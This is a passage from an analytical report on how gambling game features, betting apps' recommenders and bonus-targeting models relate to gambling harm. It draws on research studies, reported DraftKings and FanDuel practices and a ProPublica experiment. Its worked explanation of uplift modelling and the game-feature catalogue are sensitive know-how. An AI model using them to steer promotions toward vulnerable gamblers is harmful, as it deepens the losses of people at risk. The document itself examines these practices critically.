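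Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, reviewed 51 studies, 41 of which covered near misses. Nine found an effect on players' motivation to continue. By the reviewers' count, 10 of 11 studies found a rise in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that indicates arousal. Players often rated near misses as less pleasant than other results, so frustration may keep them playing more than enjoyment does.

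The findings on actual betting are much more mixed. Three studies linked near misses to longer sessions, but three others found no effect on how many times people played. One study found that people bet more after a near miss, another found that they bet less, and a third found no difference. The rate of near misses may explain some of these differences. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* cites earlier work in which people persisted most when near misses made up 30% of spins, and less at 15% or 45%.

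Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, are more sceptical. They tested, first in pigeons and then in people, whether near misses prolong responding after rewards stop. If a near miss works as a small reward, it should prolong play more than a reel pattern that looks nothing like a win, but neither experiment supported that prediction. Near misses clearly excite people, but the evidence that they make people gamble more is weak.

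### Losses disguised as wins

Many modern slots let players bet on several lines of symbols at once. Barton and colleagues describe a player who bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, for a total of 75. One or two lines pay out, and the machine returns 30 credits. Although the player has lost 45 credits, the machine flashes and plays a tune as it would after a real win, so this outcome is called a loss disguised as a win.

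The way a game presents its results can make it seem more generous than it is. In a slot game that researchers programmed for a 2025 experiment, 100 spins produced 44 complete losses, 30 disguised losses (payouts smaller than the bet) and 26 real wins. The game used different sounds for wins and disguised losses, but if it had used the same winning sound for both, players would have heard it on 56% of spins while coming out ahead on only 26%. According to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, people tend to bet on the maximum number of lines, which gives them more disguised losses than real wins.

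Barton and colleagues found 11 studies of losses disguised as wins, fewer than for near misses but with more consistent results. Five found that players overestimated how often they had won. Players also preferred games with many lines, and in one study this preference was stronger among people at high risk on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). The physiological results were less consistent. Skin conductance rose after disguised losses in two studies but not in a third, and heart rate showed no consistent pattern. Players may also prefer these games because spreading a stake over many lines produces frequent small returns, so the money often lasts longer. A player could like that without mistaking any loss for a win.

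Changing the sound is a better test, because the payouts stay the same. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) had people play two versions of a realistic simulator. One played cheerful sounds after disguised losses, while the other played negative sounds after all losses. Players usually pause briefly after a win. With the negative sounds, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses. Their estimates of how often they had won also fell, though only under some conditions. The cheerful sounds are therefore part of what misleads players. It is still unclear how much money people lose because of them, since these studies mostly measure beliefs, pauses and preferences.

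### Stakes, wins and jackpots

A higher maximum stake lets a person lose more on each bet. It also makes chasing losses easier, since someone who is £100 down can try to recover it all with a single bet. In the Australian venue experiment, lowering the maximum bet to $1 was the only change that seemed to reduce harm. People on those machines played for less time, made fewer bets, lost less money, and drank and smoked less. Some may have restrained themselves because researchers were watching, but researchers also watched people on the other machines.

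A companion experiment with more than 400 people found that a lower maximum bet did not significantly reduce players' satisfaction or enjoyment. Slowing the machines from three seconds to five did reduce satisfaction slightly. If both results hold up, limiting stakes protects players more than a small slowdown does and reduces their satisfaction less.

Large wins may prolong play by giving people more money to gamble with. Auer and Griffiths found that sessions on fast games averaged 505 bets when they included a single win of more than €38. They suggest prompting players to take a break or cash out after such a win. Large wins and long sessions may also go together because someone who makes 500 spins has many more chances of a big win than someone who makes 50.

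The effect of jackpots is harder to judge. In *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior*, Leino, Torsheim and colleagues (2014) studied all 31,109 people who used Norway's state-run gambling terminals in January 2010. Games with larger jackpots attracted more bets, but this link became statistically indistinguishable from zero once the researchers accounted for other reward features and the players' age and sex. Games with a narrow range of stakes, which usually meant a low maximum, also attracted more bets. This seems to contradict the Australian result, which is the better guide to what a stake limit does because the researchers changed the limits on the machines. The Norwegian games ranged from blackjack to a wheel of fortune and differed in many ways besides their stakes.

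Some features of a game, such as a choice of visual themes, may matter very little. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) gave 990 British online slot players a £5 bonus, which they could keep or risk at 30p a spin. Half could switch between four themes, and the rest had only one. Having a choice made no difference to how long people played. The experiment excluded anyone who scored 8 or more on the PGSI, and people chose their own themes, so it doesn't rule out that matching themes to each customer has an effect. But it suggests that a casino with hundreds of similar slots could limit their speed and stakes without giving up much of its variety.

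### In-play and micro-betting

A two-hour football match used to offer one result to bet on. Griffiths and Auer note that with in-play betting, which continues after the match has started, a person could place more than 100 bets in the same two hours. Someone who loses a bet on the first goal can try to win the money back on the next free kick. Watching closely may also convince bettors that they can predict what will happen next. Micro-bets shorten the wait for a result to seconds or minutes, which makes sports betting more like a slot game.

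*Who Bets on Micro Events (Microbets) in Sports?* (2019) surveyed 1,813 Australian sports bettors. Among those who had placed micro-bets, 78% met the criteria for problem gambling, compared with 29% of those who had not. The paper concludes that micro-bets appeal almost exclusively to people with gambling problems and that a ban on these bets would be well targeted.

The figures come from an unusual group of bettors. The Conversation reports that 667 of them were micro-bettors, so about 520 micro-bettors and about 330 of the other 1,146 bettors met the criteria for gambling problems. That is nearly half of the whole sample, far above the rate among ordinary bettors. Licensed Australian operators did not offer micro-bets because sports bodies had not approved them, and many people placed them with offshore companies instead. Bettors who go to that trouble are probably more committed than most.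 In countries where mainstream apps show micro-bets beside every match, casual bettors would be more likely to try them, and the share of micro-bettors with gambling problems would probably be lower.

Farrell, Bennett and Myles (2026), in *More frequent use of live sports-betting features is associated with increased risk*, made a more careful comparison by matching 85 regular bettors who scored 5 or more on the PGSI with 84 who scored lower, so that the groups were similar in age and gender. Matching matters because young men are more likely both to try new betting products and to suffer harm. The higher-risk group still used in-play betting more, and also cash-out, which lets a bettor settle a bet early for an amount the operator offers. A randomly chosen member of the higher-risk group had about a 65% chance of using in-play betting more often than a randomly chosen member of the other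 group.

Farrell and colleagues also tested a new prediction: if harm comes from staying in a continuous loop of betting, people at higher risk should more often watch matches inside the betting app, where live odds appear beside the picture. The higher-risk group did watch in the app more often than the lower-risk group, although both groups watched the events they bet on about equally often. This makes a recommender's choice of which live stream to show almost as relevant to harm as its choice of which bet to show.

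The survey found no difference between the groups for proposition bets, a broad category that covers events within a match or season. This is weak evidence about micro-bets, because the questionnaire treated "micro", "exotic" and "proposition" as synonyms, although a proposition bet can take a whole season to settle. The groups were matched on age and gender but still differed in how often they bet. The higher-risk group bet on about eight days a month, compared with four for the other group, and so had more chances to come across every feature in the app.

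### From sports betting to the casino

A shared account makes it easy to move from a sports bet to a casino game. Someone who loses on a match at 10pm might have to wait until the next day for another match they know about. The casino is open all night and uses the same balance, so a casino tile beside the betslip may remove a natural break from betting.

The evidence that easy movement between products leads people to gamble more is much weaker than the evidence on speed or stakes. Jonsson and colleagues report that ATG's customers commonly play casino games while also betting. This was so common that the researchers left deposits out of their analysis, because they couldn't tell which product a deposit was for. In the Australian survey, micro-bettors took part in a wider variety of gambling activities than other bettors. Both findings are consistent with the effect, but keen gamblers would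 use several products however the app was designed.

An operator could settle much of this by hiding the casino from a random group of sports customers for three months and comparing their total losses with those of other sports customers. Lower total losses in that group would mean that the link to the casino adds to what customers lose. The link would matter little if the group lost about as much overall because they bet more on sports.

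### How much do these features explain?

Two large tracking studies seem to disagree about how much structural characteristics matter. Auer and Griffiths report that game features explained 7.7% of the variance in the number of bets per session at the online casino they studied. At 100%, the features would predict the number of bets exactly. They contrast their 7.7% with 42% for the Norwegian terminals that Leino and colleagues studied.

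In a Norwegian study, Leino and colleagues found that reward features, such as the return to player and the size of wins, explained 27% of the variance in how many bets people placed on each game. Betting options explained 15%. These figures come from separate models, and adding them to get 42% counts their overlap twice. The overlap is large, since how often a game paid out and how much it paid predicted 90% of the variation in its stake range. All differences between games accounted for only 31% of the variance, so the games' features could not have explained 42%. The study counted each person's bets on each game over a month, not per session, and used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extremely heavy players.

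The corrected gap, 27% against 7.7%, is still large, and the choice of outcome probably explains part of it. A monthly total reflects how often people return to a game as well as how long they play each time. The typical Norwegian player of *Ballpower*, the game with the most bets per player, placed 407 bets on it that month, while the typical player of *Opp og Ned*, the game with the fewest, placed six. Auer and Griffiths looked only at what happened after a customer had started playing, and excluded sessions with more than one type of game. Their method therefore leaves out much of a game's power to attract people and bring them back, which a recommender relies on.

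A feature that barely varies across the products studied also cannot explain much of the variation between them. The return to player ranged from 85% to 93% on the Norwegian terminals, but only from 96% to 98% across the types of game at the online casino, where slots took 97% of all bets. If every slot took six seconds a spin, speed would explain none of the difference between slots, but slowing them all to a minute a spin could still change behaviour a great deal.

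Norway also capped losses at 400 kroner a day, about $70 at the time, and made players take a break after an hour. These rules would have narrowed the differences between people, leaving games to account for more of the remaining variance. The Norwegian study covered eight games, while the online study covered 598. With only eight, a model with four reward features can fit the differences between games partly by luck. The Norwegian models also did not include speed. Neither study's percentage can serve as a general estimate of how much game design matters.

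Auer and Griffiths raised the share they could explain to 26% by adding information about each session, such as the player's largest win, and using a method that can detect sudden thresholds. Much of the rest presumably depends on the player's money, mood and history. But an average across all players can hide a large effect on a few. Newall, Hayes and colleagues give the example of £10 scratchcards, which Britain withdrew in 2019 after finding that people suffering harm bought a disproportionate share of them.

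### Do fast products cause harm or attract people already at risk?

Griffiths and Auer argue that a game's speed matters more than its type. They imagine a slot machine that allows one spin a week, on which almost nobody could develop a problem, and a lottery with a draw every few minutes, which would be dangerous. Keno is already a lottery of this kind. Scratchcards don't fit the argument as well, because people can play one after another but seldom become addicted. Griffiths and Auer suggest the delay in collecting winnings may be the reason.

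They also cite an analysis of British survey data by LaPlante and colleagues, in which no single type of gambling was linked to disordered gambling after adjusting for how involved people were in gambling overall. This supports the claim that game type is irrelevant, but it counts against the claim about speed. If fast games were especially harmful, slots should have kept some link with harm. However, fast games might cause harm by making people more involved, in which case adjusting for involvement would remove that effect.

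The rival explanation is selection, in which people already at risk choose fast products. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a taste for novelty could lead the same people both to gamble harmfully and to try every new feature. People with gambling problems do say they prefer fast games. In interviews that Harris and Griffiths describe, one explained the appeal of machines over a roulette table: "It's just you and the machine, pressing the button."

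Surveys taken at one point in time cannot show whether in-play betting causes gambling problems or attracts people who already have them, even when researchers match the groups carefully. Tracking studies have the same weakness when customers choose their own games. Following people over several years helps because it can show whether the betting or the problem came first, although an early taste for risk could still cause both.

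In the roulette experiment, random assignment decided who played slowly, so differences in personality cannot explain why that group gambled less. This is good evidence that speed affects behaviour. However, such experiments last minutes, while the PGSI covers a year. Researchers also often exclude people with gambling problems to protect them, so some of the best studies leave out the people for whom the answer matters most.

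A betting app could run a longer test through its own recommender by moving fast games down the lobby for a random half of customers. Suppose 20% of customers with the usual lobby open a fast game in a month, compared with 10% of those with the altered lobby, and average losses are £2 lower in the altered group. If the new order affects losses only by keeping people away from fast games, that £2 comes from the tenth of customers whose behaviour changed, an average of £20 each. Surveys of both groups a year later would show whether harm also fell. The test would need a large sample because most customers would behave the same way under either lobby.

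Fast games are probably linked to harm partly because people at risk choose them and partly because the games lead people to bet more. A recommender can make the first effect worse. If people at risk click on fast games more often, software that learns from clicks will show them more of these games. If the games then lead them to bet more, the software will have increased betting among the customers who were already most at risk.

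### Features a recommender could read

Most of these features are easy to record. Auer and Griffiths calculated the time between bets, return to player, frequency of wins, session length, and average bets and wins for each of 598 games, using nothing but the operator's betting records. An operator could attach similar fields to every item in its catalogue:

| Field | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
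| Seconds between bets | Times of real bets, with separate figures for the fastest players |
| Time from bet to result | Game rules, or settlement times for sports bets |
| House edge | Supplier's specification, or the margin in the odds |
| Real win rate | Share of bets that return more than the stake |
| Disguised-loss rate | Share of bets that return something, but less than the stake |
| Near-miss rate | Supplier's reel design |
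| Stake range and typical stake | Game settings and betting records |
| Largest prize and spread of wins | Supplier's specification and betting records |
| Auto-play, cash-out or live stream | Yes or no for each |
| Link to a casino game | Yes or no for each sports page |

The catalogue needs separate fields for how often a game pays out anything and how often it pays out more than the player bet. Leino and colleagues counted any payout as a win, however small. A catalogue that did the same would make a game look like it is often won even if many of its payouts were smaller than the bet. The speed at which people actually play is also more useful than the fastest speed a game allows. The Norwegian blackjack game allowed a bet every three seconds, but players took 15 seconds on average.

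New games have no betting records, so an operator would have to rely on the supplier's figures at first. Auer and Griffiths included only games with at least 100,000 bets, which a popular slot would reach quickly but a niche table game might not. Micro-bets, such as a bet on the next pitch, disappear within about a minute, so the operator would have to record speed and margin for each type of bet and apply those figures to each new bet as soon as it appears.

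## Promotions aimed at the customers expected to lose most

A recommender can move a fast game to the top of the lobby, and a bonus gives the customer a reason to open it. The bonus may be a free bet, a matched deposit or a boost, which raises the winnings on a particular bet. Bonuses cost money, and many people who receive one would have bet anyway, so an operator wants to know whose behaviour the offer would change.

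Axios' *Casinos are using AI for even greater advantage* (2019) describes IKASI, a startup that helped casinos predict which customers would spend or lose heavily and target them with incentives to keep playing. The startup said its clients included a chain with more than 20 locations. Betting apps are better placed to do this than physical casinos because they can send an offer within seconds and measure its effect by withholding it from a random group of customers.

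### How a model decides who gets a bonus

Uplift modelling starts by predicting how much each customer will lose over some period, such as the next month, if the operator sends the offer, and how much if it doesn't.

uplift = expected loss with the offer − expected loss without it

The operator sends the offer if the uplift is larger than the cost of the offer. Take two invented customers and a bonus that costs the operator £10:

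| Customer (invented figures) | Expected loss without bonus | Expected loss with bonus | Uplift | Gain to operator after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £40 | £45 | £5 | −£5 |
| B | £20 | £80 | £60 | £50 |

Without a bonus, A loses twice as much as B. But a bonus for A brings in £5 less than it costs, while a bonus for B brings in £50 more than it costs, so the model picks B. A simpler model that ranked customers by their current losses would have picked A and lost £5 on the bonus. An uplift model therefore favours the customers whose losses would grow the most because of the offer, and these are not always the customers who lose the most.

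The choice also depends on the bonus's expected cost, which is often less than its face value. Suppose a £10 free bet has a 47.5% chance of paying out £10 in winnings. Its expected cost is £4.75, so sending it to A would now earn the operator 25p, and both customers would get one. A phone notification costs almost nothing, so an operator that applied the rule strictly would send one to every customer whose expected loss it raised even slightly, at least until people got annoyed and switched notifications off.

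Estimating uplift is difficult because nobody can observe the same customer in the same month with and without the bonus. The sound method is to give the bonus to a random half of a large group, then train a separate model on each half to predict losses from customers' earlier records. For a new customer, the operator estimates uplift by subtracting the predicted loss without the bonus from the predicted loss with it. Records of past promotions are a poor substitute. If staff had always sent bonuses to heavy bettors, recipients would have lost more than other customers even if the bonuses had no effect.

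Luck also makes the uplift hard to measure. Suppose 500 customers like B receive the bonus and 500 don't, and monthly losses within each group have a standard deviation of £500. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then about £32. A true uplift of £60 would be barely distinguishable from zero, and A's £5 would be too small to detect. Theoretical loss removes much of this noise, so an operator might prefer to train its model on that.

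### Two customers with the same score

Customer B can have the same uplift whether the extra betting is for enjoyment or to chase losses. One version of B receives a free bet before a cup final, spends the Saturday betting with friends and ends the month £80 down, which she can easily afford. Another version had stopped betting after a bad week when the free bet arrived. He loses it, deposits more to win back his earlier losses, and also ends the month £80 down, with the rent due. If the model predicts that each would otherwise have lost £20, each has an uplift of £60.

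More data would not necessarily help. The operator's records may well distinguish the two customers by showing, for instance, that the second cancelled a withdrawal and made three deposits in an hour. But a model trained to predict uplift will give customers who cancel withdrawals higher scores if such customers respond strongly to bonuses. By contrast, FanDuel told Congress that its responsible gaming team monitors cancelled withdrawals, deposit history and increases in bet size as signs of risk.

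Uplift modelling could also steer bonuses away from people with gambling problems. Someone with a severe problem may bet until the money runs out, whatever the operator sends. If that person would lose £500 with or without a bonus, the uplift is zero and the rule withholds the offer. A traditional loyalty scheme that rewards people for the amount they bet would treat the same person as one of its best customers. So uplift modelling concentrates bonuses on people with gambling problems only if they respond to bonuses more strongly than others do.

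If they do, targeting can make a promotion profitable that would otherwise lose money. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 customers have an uplift of £60 and the other 950 have an uplift of £5. Giving everyone a £10 bonus costs £10,000 and raises customers' losses by only £7,750, so an operator seeking profit would not offer it. Giving the bonus only to the 50 costs £500 and raises their losses by £3,000. Those 50 people would have received nothing without the model, so in this example it leads the operator to send extra bonuses, not just redirect ones it would have sent anyway.

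### The DraftKings casino model

On 19 September 2026, The New York Times published an investigation of DraftKings that relied on former employees, several of whom spoke on the record. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) reproduces its central passages. Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, said his job was to test a machine-learning model for the company's online casino. Data scientists had trained the model on historical data, and Butts tried it on real customers.

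Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity". DraftKings labelled customers with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives, so the rest went to "elastic" customers. Butts summarised the question behind the score as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If the answer was yes, he said, the company would "open the floodgates".

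That sounds like the uplift rule in ordinary language. In economics, elasticity is how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another, such as how much sales rise when the price falls. The trade press describes the score slightly differently. *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model* (Tupikova, 2026) dates the model to 2023 and reports that it ranked casino players by how much they would lose per promotion. For the two invented customers, the extra loss per pound of bonus is 50p for A and £6 for B, so this measure would also favour B.

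But "loss per promotion" could also mean everything a customer loses after receiving an offer, including what they would have lost without it. A customer who loses £500 with or without the offer has no uplift, so they would get no bonus under the first reading but would rank near the top under the second. The score's name suggests the first reading but isn't conclusive, because companies often give scores more rigorous names than the calculations deserve, and historical data alone may not be enough to separate the two quantities.

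Two other former employees told the Times they had warned that targeting of this kind could exploit problem gamblers. They said the company told them not to put any protections in place. If their account is right, DraftKings knew about the risk and chose to go on without a safeguard.

Lori Kalani, the company's chief responsible gambling officer, replied that these tools are no different from the ones other companies use to market their products. This is fair as a description of the method, since a supermarket can use the same subtraction to decide who gets a coffee voucher. But the supermarket's customer gets more coffee, while the betting customer loses more money, which the company defends as the price of entertainment. Kalani's comparison also doesn't address whether customers with high scores were more likely than others to have a gambling problem.

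Two years earlier, Jason Robins, the chief executive, had rejected the idea that AI could make betting more addictive, saying that "there is some onus on the individual" (Burleigh, 2024, *DraftKings CEO rebuffs argument that AI could make sports betting more addictive*). Bettors do make their own decisions, but an uplift model identifies the individuals whose decisions the company has the best chance of changing, which makes it harder to treat those decisions as the customer's alone.

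DraftKings could answer much of this by comparing elasticity scores with later signs of harm in its own records. According to iGaming Times' *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (2026), the company told lawmakers in November that it does not target likely losers, but withheld figures on losses and revenue. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* reports that the company also faces a proposed class action over the promotions.

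Some coverage goes further than the evidence. Nishar writes in the present tense that DraftKings "is using" AI to target likely losers. The detailed testimony concerns a model from 2023, and it does not establish that the company still runs that model or a similar one. Nor does it cover the sportsbook, where a model would have to deal with different products and slower betting. But the casino is a large part of the business. Defector reports that online casino games bring in a third of DraftKings' revenue, although the company can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates.

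### The models DraftKings shelved

Employees also tried to predict which customers might develop a gambling problem. Jake Shannin, who worked on one such model, told the Times that even simple rules gave "a better-than-guessing sense" of who would end up needing an intervention. In early 2025 the team was ready to present the model to company officials, including Kalani, but the company cancelled the meeting that day. Two former employees said it also shelved two other attempts to build similar algorithms.

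Kalani said company leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling. She said "we evaluated that it wasn't evidence-based" and called the existing system a "better methodology". This judgement could be defensible, because "better than guessing" is a low standard and a weak model can wrongly flag many people who have no problem.

But how accurate a model needs to be depends on what the company does with it. Freezing an account by mistake is a serious imposition on the customer, whereas withholding a promotion by mistake deprives them of a £10 free bet. A model too weak to justify freezing accounts could easily be good enough for withholding promotions, particularly in a company that was already using predictions to decide who got bonuses. Kalani explained why DraftKings preferred its existing system for identifying problem gambling, but not why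 the company couldn't have used Shannin's model just to remove some names from the bonus list.

### A reporter imitates a problem gambler

Jake Pearson, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, tested how DraftKings would treat a customer who showed obvious signs of trouble. He took advice from addiction specialists, recovering gamblers and professional bettors, according to ProPublica's *Our Reporter Spent 10 Weeks Gambling on DraftKings* (2026). *Inside Our $22K Sports Betting Experiment* (Pearson, Riordan Seville and Sussman, 2026) describes his plan to bet early, late and often on both DraftKings and FanDuel, increase his stakes and chase his losses with bigger bets.

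*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes a man's experiment in betting like a problem gambler. In the first week, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night by chasing losses. The next day, DraftKings emailed him an invitation to its "VIP Showcase", a tryout for the programme that gives favoured customers extra rewards. He received his first responsible gaming prompt after he had lost thousands of dollars, clicked "I Understand" and kept betting. DraftKings sent the prompt because the law required it, not in response to how he had been betting.

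By late May he had gone from betting $40 for fun to betting $1,500 on a single game. He received a promotion for tennis bets on his phone during a two-hour session in which he placed 64 bets, some on single points. Over one weekend he played 500 rounds of online blackjack, which made up about half the bets he placed in ten weeks.

Marketplace's *Are sports betting apps doing enough to help problem gamblers?* (2026) reports that Pearson had lost $10,700 of a $22,000 budget by the end. DraftKings counted 32 responsible gaming notices sent to him by email or in the app, and he counted 14 pop-ups in the app. Some of the pop-ups were triggered by his behaviour, but a promotion offering boosted winnings on micro-bets sometimes followed the next day or even a few hours later. Kalani told him the notices had been appropriate for his behaviour, and said DraftKings cuts customers off "all the time".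 When Pearson asked how often, a spokesperson replied that the company does not disclose the number.

DraftKings sent warnings and promotions to the same customer within hours of each other, so it either had no rule blocking promotions after a warning or had one that failed. It also invited a customer to try out for VIP status the day after he had chased his losses. One account is enough to show that the company's safeguards do not reliably prevent such promotions.

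A single account can't show how often DraftKings invites customers who behave like this. Pearson could have received an invitation even if only one in twenty such customers did. The reason for the invitation is also unclear. The software may have picked him because he was losing, or because he was staking a lot, in which case a wealthy and careful bettor with the same turnover would have received the same email. The test does not show that the promotions made him bet more, because his assignment was to keep betting. He was also spending his employer's money, so DraftKings may not have seen signs that a customer in real difficulty would produce, such as failed deposits.

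Paired accounts would show whether chasing losses affects who receives offers. In each pair, both people would stake the same total, but one would bet steadily and the other would chase losses. If the chasers received more offers, the amount staked could not explain the difference. At Pearson's rate of loss, twenty pairs would cost about $428,000, which is a lot for a newsroom. A regulator with access to the company's records could make a similar comparison for much less.

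*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026), a ProPublica article, describes Joe Early, a restaurant manager who bet more than $1 million over two years and lost more than $100,000. Shortly after he joined DraftKings, a company representative contacted him three times to invite him to try the VIP programme. He rose to its second-highest level and received perks such as a chance to play on the Boston Celtics' court. As he rose, he crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers.

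Early lost roughly a tenth of what he staked, which is close to the share that FanDuel keeps from its customers in Massachusetts. Betting $1 million was therefore enough to lose that much without unusually bad luck. He says the programme fuelled his addiction by rewarding him for betting more, and that free money became especially attractive when he was short of cash. This is one man's account of his own motives, given after the damage was done, and he might have bet heavily without any perks.

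DraftKings says it sent Early hundreds of responsible gaming messages. ProPublica counted nearly 300 over two years, or about one every two and a half days. Pearson received 32 notices in ten weeks, or about one every two days. Early does not remember the messages interrupting his betting, and he pointed out that promotions were arriving at the same time. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of protection, because a company could send one every day and still keep offering bonuses.

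### FanDuel and customers who take a break

A day after the Times investigation, CBS News reported allegations about FanDuel. According to Defector's account, a former employee said the company used customer data to find people taking a break from gambling and entice them back. He also said FanDuel does not cut off problem gamblers. He recalled colleagues saying they knew what they should do, but "we don't want to slow them down from placing a bet".

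FanDuel had described its policy differently in its letter to Congress five weeks earlier. It said it does not contact customers during a timeout, which lasts between three days and a year, or during a longer self-exclusion. It also said it permanently excludes anyone who tells the company they have a gambling problem.

Both accounts could be true. Someone can take a break without using the timeout button, by not opening the app. Suppose a customer who normally bets every day hasn't opened it for two weeks. A retention model would probably treat this as a sign that the customer is leaving, and a free bet might have a high uplift because the customer is expected to lose almost nothing without it. If the customer is trying to quit, those two weeks are an achievement, and the free bet arrives when it can do the most harm. A policy that covers only formal timeouts would not protect this customer.

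Three members of Congress had already asked FanDuel whether it aims VIP perks at people who are on losing streaks or cutting back, in a letter of 10 August 2026 published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026). The letter described a customer, Terry Thompson, to whom FanDuel had offered champagne, Super Bowl tickets and invitations to exclusive parties over several years. FanDuel did not answer the lawmakers' question in its reply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they later called the company's responses "misleading and incomplete".

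In its reply, FanDuel describes some safeguards. Before inviting anyone to become a VIP, it checks the account for suspensions, notes from the responsible gaming team and the reasons for any earlier departure from the programme. It then considers the customer's behaviour on the platform, though it doesn't say there what behaviour earns an invitation. VIP managers receive salaries that do not depend on how much their customers bet. This removes an obvious incentive for managers to push struggling customers, but it doesn't affect a model that chooses whom to invite, or automatic messages.

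Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, responded to the CBS report by saying that problem gamblers are few and that FanDuel lets every customer set limits on bets and deposits. The first point is compatible with the allegation, since a small group could still receive a large share of the offers. As for the second, customers have to choose the limits themselves, and someone who sets a deposit limit of £50 a week can still receive daily messages suggesting bets.

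### Do bonuses and notifications increase betting?

The accounts from DraftKings and FanDuel show what the companies reportedly tried to do, but don't measure how much more people bet as a result. Butts's testimony is indirect evidence of an effect, because a score that sorts customers by their response to offers is useful only if some of them respond. Flutter's management also seems to believe that promotions have an effect, since it blamed part of FanDuel's slow growth on its poor handling of bonuses. But managers can be wrong about their own marketing, and they may have blamed the bonuses to excuse weak results.

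Dream11's test of its contest catalogue, which did not involve bonuses, raised spending on entry fees by 0.42%. Such a small average increase may hide large changes for some customers. If the whole increase came from one user in a hundred, and those users had previously spent an average amount, their spending would have risen by 42%. Bonuses could have similarly uneven effects, so an operator would need to publish their effect on different kinds of customer, including those with signs of a gambling problem.

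An operator's own measure of uplift can also exaggerate the increase in gambling. FanDuel says one aim of its VIP programme is to keep customers from choosing competitors. Suppose a bonus raises customer B's losses with one operator by £60, but B would otherwise have lost £50 of that with a rival. The operator correctly records an uplift of £60, but B's total losses rise by only £10. The measure can also understate the increase. If the bonus persuades someone who had quit to start again, the first month's losses may be a small part of what they go on to lose.

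Researchers running a trial that randomly withheld bonuses would therefore need to ask customers about their betting with all companies and compare their PGSI scores a year later. They should also count only losses of customers' own money. A customer who loses a £10 free bet has placed another bet but is no poorer. If the customer then deposits £50 to keep playing and loses it, the £50 should count.

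Notifications are easier to test because operators send so many of them. The software could withhold notifications at random, and the operator could compare betting in the hour after each one was sent or withheld. Pearson's experience suggests applying the same test to promotions that follow a warning. If customers who received no promotions for 48 hours after a warning deposited less than those who received them, the promotions would be undoing some of the warning's effect. If both groups deposited the same amount, blocking promotions after a warning would cost the operator very little.

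## Who supplies the losses, and whether betting serves them

The Sports Betting Alliance responded to the allegations about FanDuel by saying that problem gamblers are few. They are a small share of adults, but a larger share of the people who use certain products, and they account for a still larger share of the money lost. Their share of losses is the hardest to measure, but it matters most here because a recommender trained on revenue weights customers in proportion to what they lose.

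### How many people have a gambling problem

In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, 2.4% of adults, or about 1.3 million people, scored 8 or more on the PGSI in 2025. The rate was 4.0% among people who had gambled in the past year and 10.4% among gamblers aged 18 to 24. Among people who played online slots, online bingo or casino games, it was at least 20%, five times the rate for all past-year gamblers.

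The highest rate, ten times the average, was among people who had bet in person on events such as elections and television shows. An election bet can take months to settle, so it is unlikely to cause so many problems. People who place one in a betting shop probably bet on many other things too, and the rate for each product includes all of its customers' gambling problems, even those caused by other products. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain Year 2 topic report* (2025) found that PGSI scores are strongly associated with how often people take part in an activity as well as with the type of activity.

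Worldwide, the rate seems to be somewhat lower than Britain's 4.0% of gamblers. *What is known about gambling in lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans and queer (LGBTQ+) communities?* cites a review of 68 countries, which estimated that 46.2% of adults had gambled in the past year and 1.41% had a gambling problem, or about 3% of gamblers. The review also estimated that 8.7% of adults met a separate measure, "risk gambling".

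Comparisons like this are shaky because a survey's method can change its result by more than the difference between two countries. The National Health Service found a rate of about 1% in England in 2024, while the Gambling Commission's survey published in October 2025 put the British rate at 2.7%, according to SBC News (2026). Both surveys used the PGSI. The Commission says its survey typically produces higher scores than face-to-face surveys, and that a good part of the gap between online and in-person surveys arises because people admit to less when an interviewer is involved.

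The invitation also affects the measured rate of problem gambling. If it says the survey is about gambling, people who don't gamble tend to ignore it and heavy gamblers are more likely to answer, so the rate comes out too high. Researchers working for Connecticut's Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (DMHAS, 2024) adjusted recent American results for these differences in method, using multipliers from an analysis of 202 earlier surveys: 2.18 for a telephone survey, 2.17 for the PGSI's cut-off of 8, and 0.51 for telling people that the subject is gambling.

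New Jersey's telephone survey found a rate of 0.6%, which adjustment raises to 2.8% (0.6 × 2.17 × 2.18). Illinois found 3.8% with a survey that announced its subject and that most people completed online. Adjustment lowers that to 2.1% (3.8 × 1.1 × 0.51), with the factor of 1.1 accounting for some telephone interviews. Illinois's rate was about six times New Jersey's before adjustment and is lower than New Jersey's after it. The multipliers are averages and may not suit either state, but when corrections are this large, a difference between 1% and 2% is weak evidence that the true rates differ.

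### A few customers supply most of the money

Account records are a better guide to spending than surveys. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) analysed a year of transactions by some 140,000 people in Britain, using data from several operators. It found that the businesses depend heavily on a small number of customers, though how small varies by product. *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) cites Forrest and McHale's finding that the top 5% of sports bettors supplied 64% of sports betting revenue.

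On those figures, a bettor in the top 5% brings in about 34 times as much revenue as the average bettor in the other 95%. A 1% rise in the top group's losses would add as much revenue as a 1.8% rise in everyone else's. Software that learns from revenue will therefore learn mostly from this group.

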